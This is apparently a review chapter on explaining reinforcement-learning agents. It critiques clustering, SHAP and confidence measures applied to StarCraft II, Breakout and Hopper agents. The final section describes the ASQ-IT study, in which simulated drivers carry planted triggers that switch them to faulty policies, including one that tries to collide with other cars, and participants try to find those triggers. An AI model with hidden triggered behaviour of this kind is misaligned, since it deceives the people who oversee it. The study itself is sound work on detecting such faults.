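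If the second trace had six values of 0.3 instead of three, the distance would be 0.6, even though the pattern is the same. Small differences add up over a long trace, so two long traces can be further apart than two short ones that differ more at each moment. Sequeira and Gervasio later suggested this technique for traces of similar length. The StarCraft II traces varied considerably in length, with a mean of 160 timesteps and a standard deviation of 81. Some of the grouping may therefore reflect how long a battle lasted, unless the distances were adjusted for length.

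The calculation is also slow. A thousand traces form 499,500 pairs, and with an average trace length of 160, the tables have about 13 billion entries. The team's clustering library, SRI-AIC's *Trace Clustering*, uses the fastdtw package, which approximates the answer and is meant to be quicker. However, Wu and Keogh (2020), in *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates*, report that exact calculation is much faster in any realistic application. The approximation probably made little difference to the groups of traces, but there seems to be no reason to use it.

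### From distances to seven clusters

Hierarchical clustering starts with each trace in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. The researchers used complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a trace in one and a trace in the other. This favours compact groups, because a single distant trace can keep two groups from merging.

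Suppose the distances between five traces match those between the points 0, 1, 3, 10 and 12 on a ruler. The algorithm first merges 0 with 1, at a distance of 1, and then 10 with 12, at a distance of 2. Next it adds 3 to the first group at a distance of 3, measured from the group's farthest point, 0. Finally it joins the two remaining groups at a distance of 12.

The analyst still has to decide where to stop. The silhouette score compares how close each trace is to its own group and to the nearest other group:

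silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the trace's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for a trace that fits its group well and negative for one that would fit better in another group. A trace alone in its group scores 0 by convention. If the points are divided into {0, 1, 3} and {10, 12}, the trace at 0 has a = 2 and b = 11, so its score is 0.82. The average over all five traces is 0.79. Putting 3 in its own group lowers the average to 0.53, so two groups are better than three.

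Dividing the StarCraft II traces into eight groups gave the highest score, but one group contained only a single trace, so Sequeira and colleagues analysed the second-best division, which had seven groups. They did not publish the scores, so readers can't tell whether seven groups scored nearly as well as eight, or whether both scored clearly better than, say, four.

The numbers in this table are averages over all the timesteps in each cluster:

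| Cluster | What happens | Value | Confidence | Goal Conduciveness | Riskiness | Incongruity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marauders attack the command centre or a side building, but fail or die | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Marauders attack a side building, gain Siege Tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Marines attack an undefended command centre by a clear path, or attack a side building and die | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
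| 3 | Marines gain Siege Tanks and die attacking the other side building, while the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| 4 | Marines capture the Starport, and the Banshees destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 5 | As in cluster 4, but all the Marines die | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 6 | Marines destroy both side buildings, gain Siege Tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

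### The conditions that the clusters exposed

At the coarsest level, the traces split into those that start with Marauders (clusters 0 and 1) and those that start with Marines (clusters 2 to 6). The researchers concluded that the agent's behaviour depends on its starting unit. They concluded that it also depends on whether the agent gains Banshees, because average Value was about 0 in the two clusters where it does and −0.39 or lower in all the others.

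The three clusters with Siege Tanks are the most useful for improving the agent. They have the lowest Value and the lowest Confidence, and their Goal Conduciveness is close to 0. Low Confidence alone would be weak evidence of a problem, since it can also occur when several orders are equally good. But here the agent also predicts little further reward, and the replays show the tanks wandering about and achieving nothing after the agent has won them. The researchers' conclusion that the agent had not learned what to do with Siege Tanks is therefore reasonable, and it suggests further training in battles with a Factory.

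The clusters do less well at separating success from failure. Cluster 2 contains traces in which Marines attack an undefended command centre and others in which they die at a side building. An operator would want to know which of these to expect, but the measures don't distinguish them, perhaps because the agent's confidence in its orders was the same in both. The descriptions of the two Marauder clusters mention no victories, which suggests that the agent seldom wins when it starts with Marauders. The paper doesn't give a success rate for each starting unit, although the researchers had the data to calculate one.

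That simple calculation would have been a useful comparison for the whole method. The game picks the starting units, blocked lanes and side buildings, so the researchers could have listed the agent's success rate for each. Covering every combination would take too many battles, but 1,000 traces are enough to check one condition at a time. The clusters would then be useful only if they showed something these tables do not. The wandering Siege Tanks are probably an example, because a success rate would show only that the agent fails in battles with a Factory, not how it fails.

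Because the game assigns Marines or Marauders at random, a difference between the two sets of battles is due to the starting unit. But the agent has to defeat the Starport's guards before it gains Banshees, so traces with Banshees may also be those in which it had a stronger force or weaker opponents. Comparing all battles that have a Starport, whether or not the agent captures it, with battles that don't would avoid this problem.

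### What the distances really compared

All 13 numbers count equally in the distance between two timesteps, but ten of them are versions of Confidence or Riskiness, which nearly duplicate each other for this agent. Two timesteps that differ by 0.5 on only these ten numbers are 1.58 apart, while two that differ by 0.5 only in Value are 0.5 apart. The clustering therefore mostly compared timesteps by how strongly the policy preferred its chosen orders.

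This affects how surprising the split between Marines and Marauders is. Clusters 1 and 6 start with different units, but their averages are similar, differing by at most 0.12. Something else must have separated them, most likely the eight numbers for individual unit types. The policy outputs probabilities for all four types at every timestep, but according to Sequeira and colleagues, the game ignores orders to types that the agent does not have. Training therefore probably does little to shape the probabilities for missing units, which may look quite different from those for units on the map. If the researchers included these probabilities, which seems likely since they computed averages over unit types, the distances partly reflected which units were present. The method would still have found a real condition, but partly because the measures were already divided by unit type.

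Incongruity contributed almost nothing. Its cluster averages range from −0.01 to 0.01, so the table gives little support to the paper's statement that the agent clearly over- or underestimated its situation in some clusters. Averaging also hides brief surprises. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that Incongruity is high at the rare moments when the agent receives Banshees or Red receives reinforcements, but a single timestep with an Incongruity of 1 raises the average of a 160-step trace by only 0.006.

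Cluster 5 has the highest Confidence, at 0.72, but it also needs caution because it contains only three traces. The researchers rejected the division into eight groups because one group had a single trace, and three traces are not a much better basis for general statements. The Confidence may be high simply because the only units left were Banshees, which the agent handles most decisively.

The software produced clusters and averages, and people then worked out what the members of each cluster had in common. To help with this, the toolkit by Sequeira and Gervasio includes a script that copies a random sample of videos from each cluster. The people who described the StarCraft II clusters had designed the battle, so they knew before watching any videos that Banshees were decisive. Nobody tested whether someone without that knowledge would have described the clusters the same way. Clustering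 did reduce the work, since watching a few videos from each of seven clusters is easier than looking for patterns in 1,000 videos.

### Predicting the measures from readable features

The second analysis was meant to identify the relevant features without anyone having to notice them in a video. Sequeira and colleagues used a program that turns each moment of the battle into 529 numerical features with understandable names, such as the health of a force, its distance from the command centre or the order given to a type of unit. They then trained a separate model to predict each of the 13 interestingness numbers from these features.

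The models were boosted trees, built with the program XGBoost. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions, such as whether Blue has aircraft and whether the enemy is near. One small tree predicts poorly, so the program trains a second to correct the first tree's errors, a third to correct what remains, and so on. The final prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs.

The researchers trained the models on a random 80% of the timesteps and tested them on the rest. They report about 1.3 million training examples, which can't be right, because a thousand traces averaging 160 timesteps contain 160,000 timesteps, and 80% of that is 128,000. Even if every trace had lasted the full 250 timesteps, the total would be only 250,000. The reported test set of about 300,000 is also roughly ten times too large, so both figures are most likely off by a power of ten. The 2023 paper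 repeats them. For comparison, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded 213,407 timesteps from 1,000 battles of a related StarCraft II agent.

A more serious problem is that the researchers split individual timesteps, rather than whole traces, between training and testing. Successive timesteps of a battle are very similar. With a random 80% used for training, there is a 96% chance that a test timestep from the middle of a trace is next to at least one training timestep. A model can therefore do well by memorizing similar moments from the same battle, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict the measures in a new battle, which is what an operator needs. Keeping 200 whole traces for testing would have measured this.

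Even with this advantage, the models for Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity predicted poorly, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis. They point out that both measures depend on several timesteps, while the models received the features of only one. Of the 11 remaining models, ten predicted some version of Confidence or Riskiness, and the other predicted Value.

### Dividing a prediction among features

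A model with 529 inputs is no easier to read than the agent's own network, so the researchers used SHAP to explain its predictions. For each prediction, SHAP takes the difference from the model's average prediction and divides it among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory designed to share a group's earnings fairly among its members.

Suppose that a model predicts Value from two features, whether Blue has Banshees and whether the Red force is weak. In the situation to be explained, both are true. These invented numbers show what the model predicts on average when it knows neither feature, one of them or both:

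| Known features | Predicted Value |
|---|---|
| neither | −0.4 |
| Blue has Banshees | 0.0 |
| Red is weak | −0.2 |
| both | 0.4 |

If we add Banshees first, they raise the prediction by 0.4, from −0.4 to 0.0, and Red's weakness then raises it by another 0.4. If we add Red's weakness first, it raises the prediction by 0.2, and Banshees then raise it by 0.6. The SHAP value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders. For Banshees this is (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5, and for Red's weakness it is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. They sum to 0.8, the difference between the average prediction of −0.4 and the final prediction of 0.4. There are far too many orders to try with 529 features, but the structure of decision trees lets us compute SHAP values without trying them all, which is partly why the researchers chose boosted trees.

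SHAP values calculated for all the test timesteps show what generally influences each measure. For Value, the most important features were the distances to the command centre and to the enemy, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre. Predicted Value was higher when Blue was healthy and Red was weak. During an attack on the command centre, it was also higher when the agent was closer to it.

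This is what anyone who knows the rules would expect, so it doesn't reveal a new condition. It's still a useful check, because an agent that valued being far from its target would have a serious problem, like the Frogger agent that learned to prefer the grass to the river. The researchers don't mention Banshees in their summary of the leading features, even though Banshees distinguished the clusters with high Value. This may be because the agent uses Banshees to get close to the command centre. If the model already has the distance, information about Banshees may add little to its predictions, and SHAP would then attribute the effect to the distance.

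Overlapping features generally make such rankings less reliable. The feature program has groups such as "all Blue units" and "ground units", which are identical whenever Blue has no aircraft. The model may use either one or split its reliance between them, so two features that express the same important fact may both appear only moderately important. The SHAP values describe how the boosted trees make predictions, but the agent's own network never receives the 529 features and may respond to something else that varies with them.

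### A sudden loss of Confidence near timestep 85

To explain individual moments, the researchers selected timesteps with unusually high or low values. They identified these outliers using the interquartile range, which is the distance between the value that a quarter of the timesteps fall below and the value that a quarter exceed. A value is usually considered an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times this range below the first value or above the second. Sequeira and Gervasio's toolkit lets the analyst change the multiplier.

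If the middle half of the Confidence values for Banshees lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the range is 0.2 and the limits are 0.3 and 1.1. Confidence can't exceed 1, so only drops will count as outliers. If the middle half lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the limits are −2 and 2, and no timestep can qualify. The rule also can't detect anything that happens often. If an agent is usually unsure what to do with its Siege Tanks, low Confidence in them isn't unusual, so an analyst would have to find that weakness in the clusters or the averages.

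Sequeira and colleagues present one outlier in detail, a trace in which the agent's Confidence in its orders to Banshees dropped suddenly near timestep 85. In the replay, the Banshees stopped attacking the command centre and turned toward the Factory, while Blue units began to attack Red Marauders. The SHAP values for that moment pointed to the same changes. The researchers concluded that the Banshees, which normally attack the command centre alone, had been "forced" to help the ground units. They saw similar scenes and SHAP values in other cases of very low Confidence in Banshees, but did not report how many.

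The outlier rule was useful here because it found an odd moment in one of 1,000 traces that nobody was likely to watch in full. The explanation for that moment is less certain. Nothing in the game forces Banshees to help other units, since the agent gives each unit type a separate order. Some of the 529 features also describe the agent's own orders and movements, which come from the same policy as its Confidence. Suppose the agent orders Banshees to attack the command centre with probability 0.95 when its Confidence is high and 0.3 when it is low. It will then choose some other order 5% of the time when Confidence is high and 70% of the time when it is low. A model can use the unusual order to predict low Confidence, and SHAP will attribute much of that prediction to the order, even though the order is a result of the low Confidence and not its cause.

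Changing the scene and querying the agent again would be a better test. Yeh and colleagues did the first part of this with their related agent. They trained a model that both reconstructs scenes and predicts Value, Confidence and Riskiness, then used it to alter a scene until the prediction changed by a chosen amount. In one example, adding a target for the agent to attack raised the predicted Value. Their main method succeeded for 97% of StarCraft II requests. It changed about 83 features of the scene on average, while the nearest recorded scene with the desired value differed in about 1,746. But they measured success by the model's own predictions and didn't show the altered scenes to the agent. For the Banshees, the test would be to remove the Red Marauders from the scene and see whether the policy's Confidence recovers.

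The researchers suggest keeping ground units out of fights once the agent has Banshees, either by advising it during the battle or by changing its reward and retraining it. The companion paper offers some support. The hand-written program studied by Sequeira and colleagues follows this rule, attacking only with its Banshees and leaving its ground units in place. It destroyed the command centre in all 207 traces of a cluster in which it did this. The paper's trained agent had Banshees in all 158 traces of one of its clusters and succeeded in 70% of them. The program and the agent differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the ground units. Running the same agent again from the same starting positions, with its ground units held still, would show how many of its failures the rule prevents.

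## Breakout and a hopping robot under the same measures

The designers of the StarCraft II battle built in conditions that made some runs harder than others. In their 2023 paper, Sequeira and Gervasio also applied their measures to two standard test tasks without such differences, the Atari game Breakout and a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Across 1,000 traces of each agent, the Breakout scores varied enormously and the robot's scores hardly varied, so any interesting variation in the robot's behaviour had to occur within individual runs.

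### A Breakout agent with erratic scores

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Each destroyed brick earns points, and the player loses one of five lives each time the ball gets past the paddle. The agent learned to play using distributional Q-learning, the method from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

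Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately trained their agents to less than peak performance. The Breakout agent trained for 2 million timesteps. If each action lasted four game frames, as is usual, that is 8 million frames, or 4% of the 200 million that the 2017 paper used.

A trace ends when the agent loses a life, so one game can produce five traces, and each new life starts with the bricks left from the previous one. The agent averaged 110 points per trace, with a standard deviation of 143. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend ending an episode only when the game is over, so we can't compare this average with the whole-game scores that method produces.

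### Five clusters and an average that fits none of them

The Breakout traces differed too much in length for the alignment used on the StarCraft II traces. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore reduced each trace to six numbers, its average on each available measure, and grouped the traces by the distances between these averages. They obtained five clusters:

| Cluster | What happens | Traces | Lives left | Score | Length in timesteps |
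|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | early failure | 451 | 3.53 ± 0.75 | 11.53 ± 13.47 | 248 ± 238 |
| 1 | early success | 226 | 3.72 ± 0.45 | 318.42 ± 28.82 | 2,879 ± 1,131 |
| 2 | tunnelling behind the wall | 70 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 359.00 ± 0.00 | 740 ± 0 |
| 3 | late failure | 190 | 0.33 ± 0.47 | 29.28 ± 15.23 | 332 ± 181 |
| 4 | one repeated way of losing a life | 63 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 37.00 ± 0.00 | 166 ± 0 |

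Weighting each cluster's average score by its number of traces gives the overall mean:

(451 × 11.53 + 226 × 318.42 + 70 × 359 + 190 × 29.28 + 63 × 37) / 1,000 = 110.2

No cluster's average is within 70 points of the agent's overall average of 110. The three low-scoring clusters contain 704 traces and average 19 points, while the other two contain 296 traces and average 328. A user told to expect 110 points would almost never see a score close to that.

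Differences between the clusters' averages account for about 98% of the variance in scores, although the clustering algorithm never received the scores. This is good evidence that the measures reflect something real about how the agent is doing. The evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds because Breakout displays the score and the remaining lives on the screen. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, found signs that Atari agents use the score display when they estimate value. Unless the image processing removed these digits, they may have influenced the measures through the agent's value estimates.

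A plot of score against lives left would have revealed most of the same groups with much less work. The plot would not have explained the groups, but Sequeira and Gervasio also had to watch the videos to explain the clusters.

### What the agent does in each cluster

In cluster 0, the agent still has most of its lives but loses the ball before making much progress. Cluster 1 is also early in the game, but the agent clears a large part of the wall. In cluster 2, the agent breaks through both sides of the wall, and the ball then bounces along the top of the screen, destroying bricks from above. In cluster 3, only a few bricks remain, and the agent loses its last lives without clearing them. In cluster 4, few bricks are left, and the agent always loses the ball after a deflection on the right side near the bottom.

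The label "early success" for cluster 1 may overstate the agent's performance. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the length of these traces to the agent's good progress, but the agent scored more in cluster 2 in about a quarter of the time. They also report that the agent often destroys most of the bricks and then keeps bouncing the ball through empty space in a loop. A loop lengthens a trace without adding points, so many of the traces in cluster 1 probably contain one. In that case, the cluster combines the agent's best play with one of its main weaknesses.

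Zahavy and colleagues had used a different method to find similar behaviour in an earlier Breakout agent. They recorded the activity in the last hidden layer of its network for 120,000 game states and mapped the states so that those with similar activity were close together. Some groups of states showed the agent digging a tunnel on the left. Its value estimate rose as the tunnel deepened and was highest once the tunnel was open. The agent also kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball followed a fixed path without hitting any of them. This agreement makes it more likely that tunnelling and looping are real patterns in how such agents play, rather than products of one choice of measures.

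Sequeira and Gervasio say the clusters show both different stages of the game and different competency-controlling conditions. The second claim needs some care, because the number of bricks left in Breakout depends on how the agent played its earlier lives. In StarCraft II, by contrast, Sequeira and colleagues found clusters that followed the starting units, which the game picks at random. An operator can't simply avoid the late stages of Breakout, though a trainer could start more practice runs with only a few bricks left.

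### High Stochasticity behind the wall

The clusters differ mainly in Value and Stochasticity, and both are highest in cluster 2. Value is high there because a ball trapped above the wall destroys many bricks at little risk. While the ball is above the wall, moving the paddle has no effect, and the agent receives points in some situations but not in others that look alike. Sequeira and Gervasio conjecture that the rewards therefore seem random to the agent, which would explain the high Stochasticity.

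*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* describes a clear case of this kind in Pong. The moment when a point registers depends on internal values of the console that the screen doesn't show, so the agent's estimated returns had two separate peaks. The explanation is less certain for Breakout. The agent observes four successive images, which show the remaining bricks and how the ball is moving, so it has much of the information it needs to predict the next hit.

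Another possible cause, according to the same paper, is that estimates can be spread out even in a deterministic game because the policy keeps changing during training and the network only approximates the returns. The amount of reward at stake may matter too. When an agent expects almost no more points, its return estimates can all be close to 0, but when it expects many points at uncertain times, they cover a wider range. This would make Stochasticity rise with Value, as it does in cluster 2, even if the agent's actions made a difference throughout.

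Stochasticity, which is meant to measure randomness, was highest in the one cluster where the agent scored 359 points in 740 timesteps all 70 times. This seems to reflect the agent's limited ability to predict the game rather than randomness in the game. To test this directly, one could restart the game many times from the same moment, with the ball above the wall, and compare the spread of actual returns with the agent's estimates.

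### Repeated runs and the choice of five

A standard deviation of zero in both score and length strongly suggests that cluster 2 contains one run repeated 70 times and cluster 4 another repeated 63 times. As Machado and colleagues explain, the original Atari console had no source of randomness, and the standard emulator starts every game in the same state. If the agent also chooses its actions without randomness, it will play the same game every time. They recommend "sticky actions", which make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

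The lives column suggests that the repetition goes further. In cluster 1, an average of 3.72 with a standard deviation of 0.45 is possible only if practically all traces ended with three or four lives left, so about 63 of them must have ended with three. All 63 traces in cluster 4 ended with two lives left and, by the same reasoning as for cluster 1, about 63 traces in cluster 3 ended with one. The simplest explanation for these matching counts is that the agent played one particular game 63 times, clearing most of the wall on its second life, scoring 37 points on its third and failing again on its fourth.

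The 1,000 traces therefore contain much less information than 1,000 independent runs would. An operator can't conclude from cluster 2 that the agent tunnels successfully 7% of the time, because a slightly different start might make that run much more common or eliminate it.

Repeated traces also affect the choice of the number of clusters. The silhouette score, which measures how well traces fit their groups, was highest for 14 clusters. A trace in a group of identical traces is at distance 0 from the others, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The score may therefore have favoured 14 clusters partly because that division isolated more sets of duplicates. Removing duplicates before clustering would show whether 14 clusters still score highest. Sequeira and Gervasio chose five clusters for illustration because this gave the best balance between the number of clusters and their sizes. The analysis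 does not establish that the agent has five ways of playing.

Reducing each trace to averages also removed the order of events. If Value rises steadily from −0.5 to 0.5 in one trace and falls steadily from 0.5 to −0.5 in another, both average 0. An agent that digs a tunnel and then gets stuck in a loop may look the same as one that recovers from a bad start. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by assigning clusters within an episode, so the label changes when the agent starts doing something else.

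### Whether the agent aims for the tunnel

Watching the agent in cluster 2 dig tunnels, however often, can't establish that it has learned to do so, because a fixed habit may be sending the ball behind the wall.

*ToyBox* (2018) tested this directly using a version of Breakout with rearrangeable bricks. It gave agents boards with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick and tested whether they could hit that brick. The agents sent the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, started from a saliency map that highlighted a tunnel, which seemed to confirm that their agent was aiming at it. When they mirrored the bricks to put the tunnel on the other side, the highlighting did not follow it. They concluded that the popular story that agents aim at tunnels does not hold for all tunnels.

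These were different agents, so the results don't settle what Sequeira and Gervasio's agent had learned. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found broader evidence of such habits in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested agents, including ones trained by distributional Q-learning, on altered, mostly simplified versions of Atari games. In one version of a road-crossing game, for example, all the cars stand still. Across the whole set of changes, every type of agent did significantly worse than on the original games. A practical test for the Breakout agent is to move the gaps in the wall and see whether the agent still gets the ball behind the wall.

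### A hopping robot with steady scores

The Hopper robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, connected by three joints. At each timestep, the agent observes 11 numbers describing the positions and speeds of these parts, and chooses how much turning force to apply at each joint. It earns reward mainly for moving forward without falling. After 150,000 timesteps of training, the agent averaged 3,415 points with a standard deviation of 105. That is 3% of the mean, compared with 130% for the Breakout agent.

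Hopper has all seven measures because of the way it learned. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The agent acts in the simulator and records what happens.
2. Several neural networks learn from these recordings to predict the next observation and reward.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the networks generate short imaginary runs, which in Hopper grow from one step to 15 as training proceeds.
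4. The agent improves its policy by practising on these runs.

Each network predicts a range of outcomes. Stochasticity uses the width of this range, which represents noise in the robot's movements, and Familiarity uses the disagreement between the networks. Training the agent already required these networks, so an analyst does not have to build them.

### Profiles of the three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each measure over all the timesteps of an agent's traces and called the result its interestingness profile. They describe the averages for the three agents approximately as follows:

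| Measure | Breakout | Hopper | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | below 0 | above 0.5 | below 0 |
| Confidence | low | −0.8 | about 0 |
| Goal Conduciveness | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Incongruity | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Stochasticity | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | not available |
| Familiarity | not available | about 1 | not available |

The paper attributes Hopper's high Value to its good performance. But each agent's own extremes set the scale for Value, so any agent that is steadily in situations that are good by its own standards would have a high Value. Only the score shows how good those situations are.

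Goal Conduciveness values near 0 don't support the paper's conclusion that there were no abrupt changes, because rises and falls cancel out in an average. The evidence that the tasks are very deterministic is also weak if it is only that Stochasticity was below 0.5, since three quarters of the scale lies below that point.

The Breakout profile is also skewed toward long traces because it averages over timesteps. Cluster 1 contains 73% of the agent's timesteps but only 23% of its traces. The profile therefore mostly describes long games in which the agent did well or got stuck, and reflects little of early failure, the most common kind of trace. Averaging within each trace first, then across traces, would give every life equal weight.

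### Confidence within a single hop

Hopper, the agent with the steadiest scores, had an average Confidence of −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Sequeira and Gervasio broke this figure down by joint and found that Confidence was higher for the foot joint than for the other two. Confidence also rose and fell in a regular cycle. For the foot joint, it peaked at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air. The researchers checked this against the videos and pointed out that moving the foot has little effect while it is off the ground.

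This variation in behaviour depends on the phase of the hop and occurs in every stride, so comparing scores between runs could not reveal it. Clustering whole traces would probably miss it too, because every trace contains many complete cycles and the averages of different traces would be nearly the same.

The training method helps explain the pattern. The agent improved its policy with an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed to succeed at a task while acting as randomly as possible. It maximises

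average total of (reward + α × entropy of the policy),

where α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. The algorithm moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to the exponential of Q/α. Suppose there are only two possible actions and α is 1. If both have the same Q, each gets a probability of 0.5. If one has a Q that is higher by 3, it gets about 0.95. The policy therefore becomes decisive where the choice matters and stays random where it does not.

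For such an agent, low Confidence in mid-air results from successful training. High Confidence before the jump marks a moment when a wrong movement would have serious consequences, much like the critical states that Huang and colleagues looked for with a similar training method. An operator who treated low Confidence as a sign that the agent needs guidance would get an alarm during every hop, when help with the foot would make the least difference.

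Other experiments also show that randomness and skill can go together. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) trained policies with different fixed amounts of randomness. In Hopper and a two-legged walking task, training with more random policies led to final rewards two to eight times as high as training with the least random one. In a third task, the final rewards were similar. The randomness helped during learning, so this does not prove that a finished policy should be random. It is still a good reason not to treat low Confidence as a defect in itself.

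There is also a technical reason to be cautious about the −0.8. The policy for each joint is a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Because a robot's joints can apply only a limited force, many agents pass the number drawn from the curve through a function that squeezes it between −1 and 1. With one common function, the hyperbolic tangent, a curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives forces between −0.76 and 0.76 about two thirds of the time. If the mean is 3 instead, the same share of forces lies between 0.96 and 1.00, so the robot does almost the same thing every time. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) points out that shifting the mean changes the entropy of the executed action but not that of the original curve. If the toolkit calculated Confidence from the original curve, as its description suggests, it may have missed moments when the robot was effectively certain to push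 a joint to its limit.

The robot's steady scores don't rule out failures under other conditions either. *Learning from the Test* (2026) examined a different Hopper agent, which averaged 3,162 points and succeeded in 97 of 100 ordinary runs. A two-hour automated search that repeatedly made small changes to the robot's starting position and speed found an average of 154 failures, such as falls. Sequeira and Gervasio did not search for starting states that would make their robot fall, so its Familiarity of about 1 describes only the situations in its normal runs. Starting their robot from states like those the search found would show whether Familiarity drops before it falls.

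## Driving agents whose behaviour changes on a trigger

Nobody knew beforehand where the Breakout agent would fail, so its clusters could not be checked against a known answer. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024) avoided this problem by building simulated drivers with a planted fault. Each car drives normally until a certain event occurs, such as being in lane 2 above another car, and then a different policy takes over. The researchers had chosen the event, so they could score people's attempts to identify it.

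ASQ-IT lets its user choose which clips to see, whereas Sequeira and Gervasio apply the same formulas to every timestep of every trace. Yotam Amitai and other colleagues ran two related projects, both using a simulated highway. In one, they let a second agent pick out revealing situations, and in the other they proposed that users define a behaviour as a number.

### Asking for clips by start, end and constraint

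The user sees a four-lane highway from above, with lane 1 at the top of the screen and lane 4 at the bottom. The agent drives a green car among blue ones. ASQ-IT works in four steps:

1. Someone who knows the task writes a list of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a single frame, such as "the green car is in lane 1" or "the green car is behind another car".
2. The program records runs of the agent and works out which predicates are true in each frame.
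3. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end, and can add a constraint on what happens in between. A predicate may have to stay true, stop being true or give way to another.
4. The program turns these choices into a formula and shows clips that satisfy it.

Suppose a user wants to see the car move from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car. ASQ-IT expresses this in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time:

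lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "in the next frame" and U means "until". The program reads a trace forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where that clip starts. This took 0.19 seconds on average, after 1.2 seconds to process the formula.

The highway predicates describe only what happens on the road, so ASQ-IT doesn't need the agent's value estimates or action probabilities. The menus allow 30,000 different queries. Amitai and colleagues chose menus after people in pilot studies wrote requests that were too vague for a program, such as clips where the frog in Frogger "takes time before jumping on a log". In a test with 38 people, about 90% of answers were correct on four of the six multiple-choice questions about queries. Most mistakes came from confusing the cars' relative positions or ignoring the query's constraint.

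ASQ-IT shows only clips that satisfy the query, which users can easily misunderstand. One participant in the later study asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to see the agent fail to get there, and the experimenter had to explain that the results would not include such failures. Likewise, someone who asks for moves from lane 1 to lane 4 sees only completed moves and learns nothing about how often the agent crashes on the way.

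### Finding the planted trigger

Each faulty driver combines two trained policies. The top-lane driver starts to favour lane 1 once it has been in lane 4 below another car. The collision driver starts trying to hit other cars once it has been in lane 2 above another car. "Above" and "below" refer to positions on the screen.

The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, which showed up to four randomly chosen matching clips per query and more on request. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that chose Pac-Man clips by importance, and could move back and forth through 40 clips. The ASQ-IT group was larger because the researchers wanted to observe how people query an agent. Each participant thought aloud in a session of about 45 minutes with the paper's first author. There were three tasks:

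1. Elimination: use the system to choose the top-lane driver's trigger from four options.
2. Hypothesis: watch two clips of the collision driver, in which both the trigger and the fault appear, and suggest possible triggers.
3. Verification: use the system to test these suggestions, add new ones if necessary and settle on one answer.

In the last two tasks, participants scored 3 points for naming the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several suggestions, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for an unrelated one. *ASQ-IT* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example of a partly correct answer: naming only one of the trigger's two conditions.

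All eight ASQ-IT users solved the elimination task, six of them as soon as they queried the right option. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for each option to appear in a clip, and mostly chose the one they had seen most often. The paper doesn't say how many of them were right. It gives individual scores for the collision driver, which produce these totals:

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
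|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Mean score for the first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean score for the final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Mean number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

The final answers alone can't establish the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for ASQ-IT. Five of the 13 participants found the exact trigger. If those five had been spread at random over the two groups, the HIGHLIGHTS group would have had one or none of them 32% of the time. The groups also differed before they used either system on the collision driver. After watching the same two clips, the HIGHLIGHTS users made better suggestions, which may be due to chance or to what they had learned from the elimination task.

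Both ASQ-IT users who first suggested the right trigger kept it, while three of the four HIGHLIGHTS users who had it gave it up for a broader, only partly correct answer. To find out whether the lane matters, a person has to see the car above another one in a different lane. ASQ-IT users can ask for such clips, but HIGHLIGHTS users see them only by chance. One HIGHLIGHTS user complained that even 100 more clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help refute a hypothesis. HIGHLIGHTS also tended to select moments just before a crash, which did not always include the trigger.

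Two of the six ASQ-IT users who started without the right trigger later found it. One of them first suspected that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, and needed nine queries and 72 clips to reach the right answer. But another participant became more confident after querying in an answer that was only partly right, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias.

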